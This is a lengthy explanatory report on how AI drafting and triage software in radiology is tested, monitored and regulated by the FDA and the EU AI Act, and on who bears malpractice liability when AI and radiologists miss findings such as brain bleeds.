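On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that explicitly draws on medical training. It covers devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text, so it applies to software that writes draft reports but not to most of the triage and detection software now in use.

The FDA's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes, and lawyers and consultants disagree on this point. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, while those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From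 The Past* argues that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation.

Formal guidance may take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance came years later.

The FDA proposes to judge a product's risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information that does not direct any action, to giving information that points to a particular action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. Harm ranges from limited to severe.

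*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for companies, relays some of the agency's examples of risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that acts just as independently to start clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake with the stroke drug could kill the patient.

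These examples don't settle where a draft radiology report belongs. A draft that only a radiologist sees gives a specialist information to check, but if it says a scan shows no bleeding, it could still lead to the patient being sent home. The FDA also asks whether software is riskier when generalists use it than when specialists do, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If so, the same chest X-ray draft could rank higher in Hartford HealthCare's emergency departments than on a radiologist's workstation. Covington says the FDA has not specified how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for medical devices.

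### The examination

Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning on a selection of the cases the doctor might meet, and then supervisors watch the doctor work. The FDA is considering the same approach for generative AI, because nobody could test every possible input and output. It calls the two stages benchmarking and clinical confirmation.

Benchmarking means testing the product on large sets of cases outside the clinic. The FDA lists ten elements to choose from, covering safety, clinical skill, performance in varied conditions and the ability to carry out multi-step tasks. Several would suit chest reports, such as accurate measurement, consistent answers on repeated runs and equal performance across groups of patients. Another is calibration, or how well the software's confidence matches its accuracy. The FDA would treat false confidence on uncertain matters as a safety failure.

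The FDA wants to evaluate the finished product as users will see it, not just the model inside. A model that drafts reports may invent comparisons with earlier X-rays when it receives none, so its results depend partly on what the product gives it. The FDA also warns about public test sets. A model may have been trained on the same cases, the set may have become too easy to distinguish good products from better ones, or its patients may differ from those in real hospitals.

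The second stage, clinical confirmation, could use any of five methods. The FDA says not every product would need a prospective study, in which researchers follow new patients from the start. The table applies the methods to radiology.

| Method | How it could work in radiology | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective testing | Run the model on past scans, as Mosaic did with 237,905 examinations | How radiologists respond to the drafts |
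| Shadow deployment | Run the software live but hide its output, as Northwestern did for collapsed lungs | Whether radiologists would catch its errors |
| Standardised patient interactions | Use trained actors, which has little relevance to software that only reads images | Accuracy on scans |
| Clinician adjudication | Have radiologists grade the drafts, as in the Seoul studies | Errors that the graders also miss |
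| Prospective study | Let radiologists use the drafts on new patients, ideally assigned at random | Rare errors, unless the study is very large |

Most of these methods test the software but not the radiologist who will use it. Automation bias appears only when a radiologist sees the output, so a product could do very well in shadow deployment and still lead radiologists into mistakes.

The choice of pass mark has a similar problem. For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. The AI in Agarwal's experiment would easily have beaten the median radiologist, yet showing its estimates to radiologists did not improve their performance on average. Lenz raises the more basic objection that the FDA has skipped the question of how a device maker should define acceptable performance. She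 considers benchmarking and confirmation to be new names for checks that every maker already performs.

Grading thousands of reports also takes a lot of expert time. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) compares fixed test sets, human graders and other AI models as ways to evaluate medical AI, and describes a trade-off between rigour and practicality at scale. Innolitics favours having people grade 1,000 reports, then using the graded reports to train a language model to grade the rest. The FDA would expect an AI grader to be independent of the product's maker, as a human grader would have to be. But even an independent AI grader may have learned from radiology reports similar to those used to train the product, and may overlook the same findings.

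For now, each manufacturer usually submits its own test results to the FDA, and hospitals have no common test for comparing drafting products. Few generative products have reached that stage. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics counts one narrow exception, UpDoc, which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision and was cleared by the FDA in December 2025.

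### Local testing

A doctor who has passed national examinations still needs a hospital's permission to work there. The hospital checks the doctor's record and decides which procedures they may perform. The AI counterpart is acceptance testing, in which a hospital runs the software on its own scans before anyone relies on it. Dana Smetherman, chief executive of the American College of Radiology, told the FDA that the software's performance may vary with a site's workflow, equipment and patients, so sites typically have to validate it first (AuntMinnie, *ACR seeks enhancements to FDA AI risk management guidance*).

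The College approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting, as The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* (2026) reported. The College wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. According to the summary in Awesome Capital's *American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters* (2026), the parameter calls on organisations to keep an inventory of their AI tools, test each one locally before deployment, and then monitor it for drift and safety risks. The inventory matters because a hospital that receives a warning about one version of a product needs to know whether it uses that version and on which scanners.

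A good local test may need more scans than a department expects. Suppose a hospital runs a bleeding detector on 1,000 past head CTs, of which 50 show bleeding, and the detector finds 45. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, so the hospital could not tell an excellent detector from one that misses a fifth of bleeds. Narrowing the interval to about three percentage points either side would take roughly 400 scans with bleeding, or 8,000 scans at the same prevalence.

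The hospital could save work by searching its archive for 400 reports that mention bleeding. That search would leave out every bleed that the original radiologist missed, so the test would not show whether the AI finds the bleeds that people overlook. The hospital would also need a separate set of normal scans to measure false alarms.

Small hospitals may not have enough scans or staff for this. The American Hospital Association, commenting on an earlier FDA consultation, asked the agency to address the lack of resources, particularly in rural hospitals and those that treat many uninsured patients, according to the trade magazine 24x7. These hospitals may also not have a specialist on hand to catch the AI's mistakes.

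### Earning independence

A hospital could give AI more independence in stages, as residency programs do with trainees. The software might begin in shadow mode, then show drafts only to radiologists who had already recorded their own reading, and later let radiologists start from the draft. In the final stage, it could report one kind of normal scan autonomously, with radiologists checking a sample. The hospital would decide in advance how good the software's record had to be for each step.

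GE HealthCare, which sells scanners and imaging AI, argues that AI should earn trust as a resident does. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard propose something similar in a medical journal, according to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*. They want generative AI to go through supervised practice and regular assessment, because no test before sale could cover everything it might do. GE HealthCare and Google have a commercial interest in such a scheme, since companies could start selling a product with a modest role and widen it later. But a fair version would also hold back products with a poor record.

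An attending grades a resident's report before any correction. To judge AI the same way, a hospital has to keep the unedited draft as well as the signed report. Many of the edits between the two will only change the style.

A good record may also tell a hospital less about how AI will perform on other findings than it would for a resident. A resident who reads pneumonia and fractures well has probably learned to search the whole image, which helps with rarer conditions too, whereas AI that reads them well may have learned little that helps with anything else. Any promotion would therefore have to be limited to particular findings and kinds of patient, and the hospital would need enough cases of each to judge the AI's performance.

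At present, manufacturers define what a product is for and the FDA authorises it for that use. A US hospital whose drafting software performed excellently for two years would still have no authorised category of autonomous reporting to move it into. The American College of Radiology argued in its *ACR Response to OSTP RFI on AI Regulatory Reforms* (2025), a letter to the White House science office, that even autonomous AI should run only under the oversight of credentialed users who take responsibility for it.

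### The overread

The FDA's paper describes three ways to monitor a product in use. The manufacturer could repeat the original benchmarks, independent clinicians could review a sample of real outputs, or someone could track the results for signs of drift. Reviewing a sample is closest to an overread. The agency's earlier draft guidance on AI devices encouraged monitoring but did not require it, which the American College of Radiology criticized in comments reported by RAPS. The College has set up Assess-AI, which *ACR Comments on AI Action Plan* describes as the first large US registry for monitoring how AI performs in practice.

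How much a sample can reveal depends on its size. Suppose radiologists review 500 randomly chosen scans that their colleagues reported from AI drafts, and find major discrepancies in 10. The rate is 2%. The usual measure of its uncertainty is the standard error, where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of scans:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either side of the rate. This approximation is crude with only 10 errors, and an exact calculation gives an interval of about 1.0% to 3.6%. If the radiologists reviewed ten times as many scans and found 100 major discrepancies in 5,000, the rate would still be 2%, but the interval would be about a third as wide, at about 1.6% to 2.4%.

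Suppose the department reviews 500 scans every month and investigates whenever it finds 15 or more major discrepancies. If the true rate stays at 2%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 8% of months, or about once a year. If the rate doubles to 4%, the department has about a 90% chance of noticing in the first month. If it rises only to 3%, the chance is about 50%.

This review would take 25 to 33 hours a month at Leiden's pace of three or four minutes per chest X-ray. Reviewing head CTs would take at least 67 hours a month, at about 8 minutes for a normal scan. Hospitals could share the work by pooling results, although a pooled average could hide one hospital where the software does badly.

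In the study by Babiarz and Yousem, neuroradiologists also had clinically significant disagreements with their colleagues about 2% of the time, so some of the discrepancies in the sample would have occurred without AI. To estimate how many, the department could review an equal number of scans that radiologists had reported without a draft.

### Errors that both readers miss

Counting how often radiologists change a draft takes much less work than reviewing a sample, and Mosaic already does it. But the count includes only errors that radiologists notice.

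Suppose the AI leaves 100 abnormalities out of its drafts each month, and radiologists add 80 of them. The log records those 80 omissions, and the other 20 abnormalities are missing from the signed reports. A year later, the AI still omits 100 abnormalities a month, but the radiologists trust it more and add only 40. Now 60 are missing from the signed reports each month, yet the AI seems to have improved because the log records half as many omissions.

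Blinded sampling can expose errors shared by the AI and the radiologist who signed the report. A second radiologist reads a random selection of scans without seeing the AI draft or the signed report, and the department then compares the three readings. If they differ, another reader decides which is right without knowing which came from the AI. The selection has to include scans on which the AI and the first radiologist agreed, because any shared errors will be among those.

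Even a blinded reader may overlook a very faint abnormality, and a random sample contains few examples of a rare finding. If 5% of head CTs show bleeding, a random sample of 500 contains about 25 bleeds, and software with a 10% miss rate would miss only two or three. A department worried about missed bleeds should therefore also review patients who came back within a few days of a scan that the AI had cleared, and count these cases separately.

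### Feedback and remediation

A resident who misses a bleed overnight hears about it in the morning and will probably look more carefully the next night. A radiologist who adds a missed bleed to an AI draft corrects that patient's report, but the software will usually make the same mistake on similar scans. It improves only if the hospital reports the error to the manufacturer and the manufacturer changes the product.

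Retraining software on signed reports also trains it on the AI errors that radiologists accepted. An update can improve software on one finding and make it worse on another, whereas a resident who learns to spot small bleeds seldom gets worse at spotting fractures. The FDA suggests retesting a changed product against the original benchmarks. It is considering requirements that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. A predetermined change control plan is an intermediate option, in which the agency agrees in advance which changes a company may make and how it must test them.

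The hardest changes to control may come from outside the company, because many generative products depend on a model that another company develops and can alter. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether a fixed nightly test would be enough to detect such changes. The test would quickly reveal a large change, but only for the findings it included. The FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers could promise to give notice of updates, but it concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose much.

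If a resident keeps making serious errors, the residency program can arrange extra teaching, restrict their duties or eventually dismiss them. A hospital can restrict AI to certain patients, turn off one type of finding, go back to an earlier version or stop using the product, but only the manufacturer can correct the underlying fault.

Neither system has an agreed error rate that triggers action. Dean and colleagues found no British standard for residents. A program director can make up for this by talking to the resident and the attendings, but a hospital using AI needs a written rule. In the monthly review above, 15 major discrepancies could lead to a second sample of 500, and 15 more in that sample could take the software out of use. If the true rate were still 2%, the chance of two false alarms in a row would be below 1%. If it had doubled to 4%, the rule would stop the software about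 80% of the time.

### What the comments dispute

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over the word "competency". In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, supports the two axes but objects to broad claims that a product is competent. It wants tests of specific tasks that show where a system works reliably and where it does not.

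The Chamber's concern makes sense for radiology, because if a product were labeled generally competent, people might trust it on findings that nobody had tested. But testing every finding separately may be impossible, as Cognita's chief executive argued. A practical examination would probably test the common and dangerous findings one by one and sample the rest.

The Chamber also wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing products on the grid, so that similar products are treated alike. It opposes sharp boundaries between categories because they could encourage companies to design around a category instead of reducing risk. For software that tells patients when to seek care, it argues that the FDA should count unnecessary advice to seek care as a mistake, as well as failure to advise it when needed, since unnecessary visits can also do harm.

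A larger dispute is over when to test AI. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version of the software in one set of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also says the change would save companies money before they have any revenue. But monitoring finds errors only after they have affected patients. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

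A manufacturer petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket notification if developers monitored their products, gave users more information and limited distribution to certain sites. The American College of Radiology urged several changes to the proposal and, in its *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), supported continuous monitoring after deployment.

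Manufacturers and radiologists had also disagreed in earlier consultations about whether AI needs new rules. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality-system rules, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. MedTech Dive reported that MDMA, another manufacturers' group, said software that does not change after sale may not need ongoing monitoring. But drift can affect unchanged software too.

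The American College of Radiology, by contrast, stressed local acceptance testing, governance and continuous monitoring. Hospitals took a position between the two, asking the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk products. These groups broadly accept that someone should monitor how AI performs, but extra monitoring requires money and staff time. In its paper, the FDA gives manufacturers the main responsibility and asks what clinicians, hospitals and others should contribute.

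### Where AI differs from a resident

A resident who is unsure can phone the attending and explain why. The attending can ask what the resident saw, and may learn that the patient moved during the scan or that the resident never looked at the skull base. Generative AI can also explain its answer, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer. In Song's experiment, better explanations made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A reliable score for flagging uncertain scans to a radiologist may be a better substitute for the phone call than a persuasive explanation.

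A resident's blind spot affects the patients on their own shifts, whereas an AI product's blind spot affects patients at every hospital that uses the same version. Mosaic's models had drafted reports on nearly 8 million examinations by October. If a single version drafted that many reports and made a particular error in 1 of every 10,000, the error would occur about 800 times. A department with a few thousand scans might never notice the pattern, which is a good reason to pool data across hospitals.

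The same uniformity makes some faults easier to correct. A manufacturer that finds the cause of an error can fix it everywhere with one update, while a teaching hospital has to train each new group of residents. Testers can also give AI far more cases than a resident could read. The typical graduate in Weinberg's study had received scores on about 2,700 preliminary reports over several years, while software can process many thousands of archived scans. Testers can also run exactly the same cases again after an update, whereas a resident would remember some of the answers.

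AI does not get tired, so it should avoid the rise in residents' errors late in a night shift. The radiologist checking its drafts still gets tired, so a hospital could lose some of the benefit if it responded to faster drafting by giving that radiologist more scans.

These differences suggest that it is not enough for an attending to overread AI's preliminary reads as they would a trainee's. AI can repeat one mistake widely, so it needs more testing before use and more data from many sites afterwards. Both are easier to arrange than for a person because AI can be run on the same test repeatedly.

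### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals more directly with the person checking the AI. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A medical device that uses AI generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as with ChestLink.

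The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop the system. Article 14 specifically mentions automation bias and requires the system's design to help overseers stay aware of it. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

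Experiments by Bernstein and by Agarwal suggest that awareness alone may achieve little. A radiologist may also have full authority to reject a draft but too little time to examine the scan. A hospital that took the article seriously would provide training, but it would also review workloads and measure how often radiologists catch known errors.

Article 14 does not expressly require a radiologist to check every report. For some uses of AI that identify people from their faces or other physical features, it requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for medical images. Other laws may still require a doctor's review, and the hospital in Leiden believes they do.

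These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk AI. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Europe's existing rules for medical devices continue to apply in the meantime.

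### How will future attendings learn?

All of these arrangements depend on radiologists who can recognise a wrong report. Today's attendings developed that skill partly by reading scans before being told the answer. If AI does the first read, residents may spend more of their training correcting its reports and less searching images themselves.

ACGME's limit on having residents re-review reported scans offers some protection, but it does not settle whether an AI draft counts as a report. If it does, correcting drafts all night would be the kind of work ACGME limits. Otherwise, a program could follow the rule and still give residents little practice at reading scans without a draft.

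A program could have residents write their own preliminary read before they see the AI's. They would learn from comparing the two, and the attending would receive two separate opinions. This takes more time, which is scarcest at night, when a quick first answer helps patients most. A department could make an exception for urgent scans by letting triage software move them up the queue, while still hiding any AI draft until the resident had phoned in a result. This would preserve much of the benefit of triage and still give residents most of the practice.

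AI could also improve training. It could comment on a resident's report immediately, while the resident still remembers the scan, and find archived cases of the conditions that the resident most often misses. But residents would learn the AI's errors as well, so an attending would still have to settle disagreements between the resident and the AI.

Residents also need to practise supervising AI, which is a different skill from reading scans without it. An eight-hour simulated night like the one at Cottage Health could test both. Residents could read half the cases without AI and half from AI drafts, some with planted errors. A resident who did well only with correct drafts would not be ready to work alone. Repeating the test each year would show whether residents' unaided reading was still improving.

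The Munich and Aachen experiments measured how residents performed with AI over a limited set of scans, so they can't show how several years of using it affect a trainee. To find out, programs would have to give different groups of residents different amounts of unaided practice, then test all of them without AI at the end of training and again after some years as attendings. Hospitals that adopt AI drafting for every resident at once will have no comparison group.

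## Who answers for an error when AI and a radiologist read the same scan?

Some missed findings will harm patients even if a hospital tests its AI well and trains the people who check it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that, in both US and German courts, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done. A wrong report alone isn't enough to win a case, because competent radiologists also miss things.

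### When a resident makes the mistake

Suppose a resident misses a bleed on a scan at two in the morning and the attending misses it again at seven. The attending is responsible for the overread and for supervising the resident. The patient could claim that the attending read the scan carelessly, didn't answer the resident's call for help, or let the resident work alone too early in training.

The hospital normally has to pay for the resident's negligence because it employs the resident. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and it applies even if the hospital's managers did nothing wrong. The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was careless, for example in how it staffed the night shift. Some attendings work for a separate practice, which is then liable for their negligence. Many US courts also hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed the attending was hospital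 staff.

Inexperience is not much of a defence in English law. In the leading case, Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority, a junior doctor caring for a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery. An X-ray showed the mistake, but he missed it, and so did the senior registrar he asked to check the X-ray. The baby received too much oxygen and became nearly blind. In 1986, the Court of Appeal held that a junior doctor must meet the standard of the post he fills, however new he is to it. It found the registrar negligent but cleared the junior because he had asked a senior colleague to check. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial because nobody had properly established that the oxygen caused the blindness.

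US courts are divided. Some compare a resident with other residents at the same stage, and others with a fully trained doctor.

### When the first reader is a product

AI holds no medical licence and owes the patient no professional duty, so a court can't find it negligent, and the patient has to bring any claim against a person or an organisation. The radiologist or the treating doctor may have been negligent in how they used the AI. The hospital may have been negligent in choosing it, testing it, or deciding how many scans each radiologist should check. The manufacturer may be liable for a defective product.

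Under US product liability law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. For some defects, the patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, and a manufacturer usually has to warn only the doctor, not the patient. The US Supreme Court held in Medtronic v. Lohr (1996) that FDA clearance through the 510(k) route, which most AI devices have used, does not generally block a patient's claim under state law.

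A missed bleed is weaker evidence against a manufacturer than against a radiologist. A court can ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the blood on this scan. But software with a stated sensitivity of 90% misses 1 bleed in 10 even when it works as described. To prove a defect, the patient would have to show that the design was unreasonably unsafe, that the software performed worse than the manufacturer claimed, or that the manufacturer hid a known weakness. That takes data from many scans, and the manufacturer holds most of it.

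The manufacturer can also argue that it left the decision to a doctor. The junior in Wilsher escaped liability by asking a senior to check his work, and most radiology AI comes with instructions that a clinician must check its output. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review of the law in the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable.

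### One missed bleed, four versions

Suppose the man who fell has also lost strength in one arm. His doctors suspect a clot is blocking an artery in his brain, and they plan to give him a clot-dissolving drug unless the head CT shows bleeding. The CT shows a small bleed, but he gets the drug anyway. The bleed grows and leaves him permanently disabled. Who might be liable depends on how the error happened.

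| What happened | Possible defendants | What the patient must prove, apart from causation |
|---|---|---|
| AI missed the bleed and the radiologist agreed | Radiologist, hospital, manufacturer | A competent radiologist would have seen it, the hospital used the AI carelessly, or the software was defective |
| AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist overruled it | Radiologist, hospital | A competent radiologist would have recognised the bleed |
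| A stroke team acted on an alert before a radiologist's review | Stroke doctor, hospital, manufacturer | A competent stroke doctor would have ruled out bleeding first, the hospital's procedure was unsafe, or the manufacturer's warnings were inadequate |
| An autonomous report wrongly showed no bleeding | Hospital, manufacturer, perhaps the treating doctor | The hospital should not have relied on the software without review, the software was defective, or the treating doctor ignored other signs of bleeding |

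Causation needs separate proof, because the man might have been disabled by the bleed even without the drug. Courts usually ask whether the error more likely than not caused the injury. If the drug never helps a patient with a bleed like his, the probability is:

probability that the drug caused the disability = (recovery rate without the drug − recovery rate with it) ÷ (1 − recovery rate with it)

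If 80% of such patients recover well without the drug and 50% with it, then 50 of every 100 who receive it do badly. Twenty of them would have done badly anyway, so the drug harmed the other 30, and the probability that it caused a given patient's bad outcome is 60% (30 ÷ 50). If the recovery rates were 60% and 45%, the probability would be only 27% (15 ÷ 55). The claim would then usually fail, even though the drug had clearly made a bad outcome more likely. Some US states allow reduced damages for a lost chance of recovery.

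When the AI and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the AI's result doesn't excuse the radiologist, who still has to examine the images. The radiologist might argue that the AI's miss shows the bleed was hard to see, but AI sometimes misses things that are obvious to people. The claim against the manufacturer depends on what the software does. If it is triage software, the radiologist was always going to read the whole scan, so the patient would have to show that the missing flag delayed or misled the radiologist. A draft report stating that there was no bleeding would be easier to link to the error.

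The manufacturer's warnings could also matter. The Viz.ai detector described earlier found only 44% of bleeds in the brain's fluid-filled chambers. If a manufacturer knew of such a weakness and didn't disclose it, the patient would have a stronger claim against the manufacturer, and the radiologist could more easily justify trusting the result. If the hospital knew and didn't tell its radiologists, much of the fault would be the hospital's.

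When a radiologist overrules a correct AI flag, the patient has little basis for a claim against the manufacturer, because the software worked. The flag also helps the patient's case against the radiologist, because it shows that the radiologist had a specific reason to look again. According to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article on AI and the pressures of the job, some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings in the picture archive.

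But a radiologist has to overrule many flags, since about half were false in the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs. The court should therefore ask whether it was reasonable to reject this flag, given what the images showed. A short note written at the time would help the radiologist explain the decision.

**When the stroke team acts first.** Software that looks for blocked arteries, not bleeding, sends an alert, and the team gives a clot-dissolving drug before anyone has checked the plain CT for blood. The FDA expects specialists to open the full-quality images before making a treatment decision, so the main claim would be against the doctor who gave the drug. The hospital could also be directly at fault if its written procedure encouraged the team to act on alerts. A radiologist who had not yet opened the scan would probably not be at fault unless the delay was unreasonable.

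The manufacturer would point to its instructions not to rely on the alert for diagnosis. The patient could reply that misuse was foreseeable, because the FDA warned in 2022 that some users might not understand what these products were for.

When software reports on a scan autonomously, no radiologist has read it, so the patient has no radiologist to sue. The most obvious defendant is the hospital that removed the radiologist's review. The FDA has no category for autonomous reports, and the evidence for ChestLink, which produces them, covers only chest X-rays. A hospital that used such software on head CTs today would therefore find the decision hard to defend.

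A harder case could arise if regulators approved an autonomous product for head CT and a hospital tested and monitored it properly. Software with 99.9% sensitivity would still miss 1 bleed in 1,000. If the man's bleed were the one it missed, there would be no careless doctor or hospital to sue and no defective product. Patients already face a similar problem when a careful radiologist misses a faint bleed, but they can ask a court to examine how the radiologist read the scan.

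### How mock jurors judge the radiologist

In the United States, a jury of laypeople often decides whether a doctor was negligent. Michael Bernstein, who also ran the chest X-ray experiment with planted errors, and his colleagues tested how AI might affect that decision. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment, published in NEJM AI.

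The 1,334 participants each read a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff, the person suing. The percentages come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| Version of the case | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
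|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew that 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and participants knew that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the bleed, the share of participants siding with the plaintiff was 16.6 percentage points higher than when the case involved no AI. An AI that agreed with the radiologist made no clear difference unless participants learned how rarely its "normal" results were wrong. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong removed the penalty for overruling it in the bleeding case, but had much less effect in the cancer case. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two diseases and their outcomes differently.

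Bernstein thinks many people assume that AI is almost always right, so learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who disagrees with it. If so, the choice of error rate could matter in court. In the earlier example, 51% of the software's flags would be wrong in a hospital with 50 bleeds per 1,000 scans, but only 18% in a trauma centre with 200. The radiologist's lawyer would prefer the jury to hear 51%, and the patient's lawyer 18%, though neither figure shows whether the bleed in dispute was visible.

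A second experiment, in Nature Health, tested whether reading order matters. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a scenario much like the man's. A radiologist dismissed a correct AI flag for a bleed, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened it. In one version, the radiologist read the CT once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the flag, and found no bleed either time.

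Of the 142 participants who read about a single reading, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read about two readings. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). The rate after two readings was close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a radiologist for deliberately reading a scan twice and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. But deference can't explain the result, because the radiologist rejected the AI's answer in both versions of the experiment. Participants may have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had taken more care. The experiment can't show whether two readings would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the bleed.

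### Would expert judges decide differently?

German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so a lay jury's view of AI might not matter there. Tacconelli and colleagues tested this with a case about chemotherapy. A hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

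When the AI recommended standard care, 1,202 US adults rated a doctor who accepted the advice 5.45 on average and one who rejected it 4.74. The 248 German doctors gave higher ratings overall, but the gap was almost identical (6.03 against 5.31). When the AI recommended nonstandard care, both groups gave similar ratings to doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had used the same chemotherapy case with 2,000 US adults, and the newer US results matched its findings.

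These findings suggest that expert judges may also be harder on doctors who reject AI advice. They apply only loosely to radiology, where rejecting an AI flag means disagreeing about what an image shows rather than departing from an accepted treatment, as rejecting standard chemotherapy does.

All these experiments simplify a trial. Participants spent minutes on a written account, didn't hear opposing lawyers question experts, and in most cases never saw the scan. They judged whether the doctor had acted reasonably, not whether the error had caused the injury or how much money the patient should receive. They also knew that the patient had been harmed, which is realistic for a malpractice case, but it means the experiments can't show how often a particular way of using AI would lead to one. The differences between versions are therefore more useful than the percentages, and 72.9% is not an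 estimate of a radiologist's chance of losing in court.

### A legal reason to agree with AI

Even so, the direction of the results gives radiologists a reason to agree with AI. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and is wrong, the flag may count against them. If they accept a false flag, the patient may need only another scan, and few people sue over that. But a false flag can also do harm. If the man had no bleed but did have a blocked artery, a false report of bleeding could deprive him of a drug he needed.

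A radiologist who agrees with an AI "normal" result seems to face no extra penalty, and may even benefit if the jury hears that such results are rarely wrong. That makes it legally safer to stop searching when the AI finds nothing, which is when the patient most needs the radiologist to look. Fear of lawsuits could therefore add to automation bias.

Bernstein's X-ray experiment gives a little evidence on whether this already happens. Radiologists accepted wrong "abnormal" labels slightly more often when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file than when they believed the researchers would delete it. The difference was only about two readings out of 40, so it could easily be due to chance.

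Hospitals could reduce the pressure by having radiologists record their own reading first, though this takes extra time. They could also keep their software's local error rates on file, so that a court could see how often its flags were wrong there.

### What courts have decided

There appears to be no published judgment that divides responsibility between AI and a radiologist who read the same chest or brain scan. Tacconelli and colleagues used an invented case partly because there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. Many malpractice claims settle privately, so some disputes may have ended without setting a precedent.

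A long delay before the first court judgments would not be unusual. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites work by the radiologist Leonard Berlin on malpractice suits in Cook County, Illinois. The first suits came more than 10 years after the introduction of ultrasound, 8 years after CT and 4 years after MRI. The FDA authorised the first stroke-alert software in 2018, so the lack of judgments by 2026 is not good evidence that such software is safe.

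The nearest US case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, concerns heart screening and doesn't involve AI in the modern sense. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes it as a wrongful-death case in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The judgment, available on Justia, is more complicated than that description.

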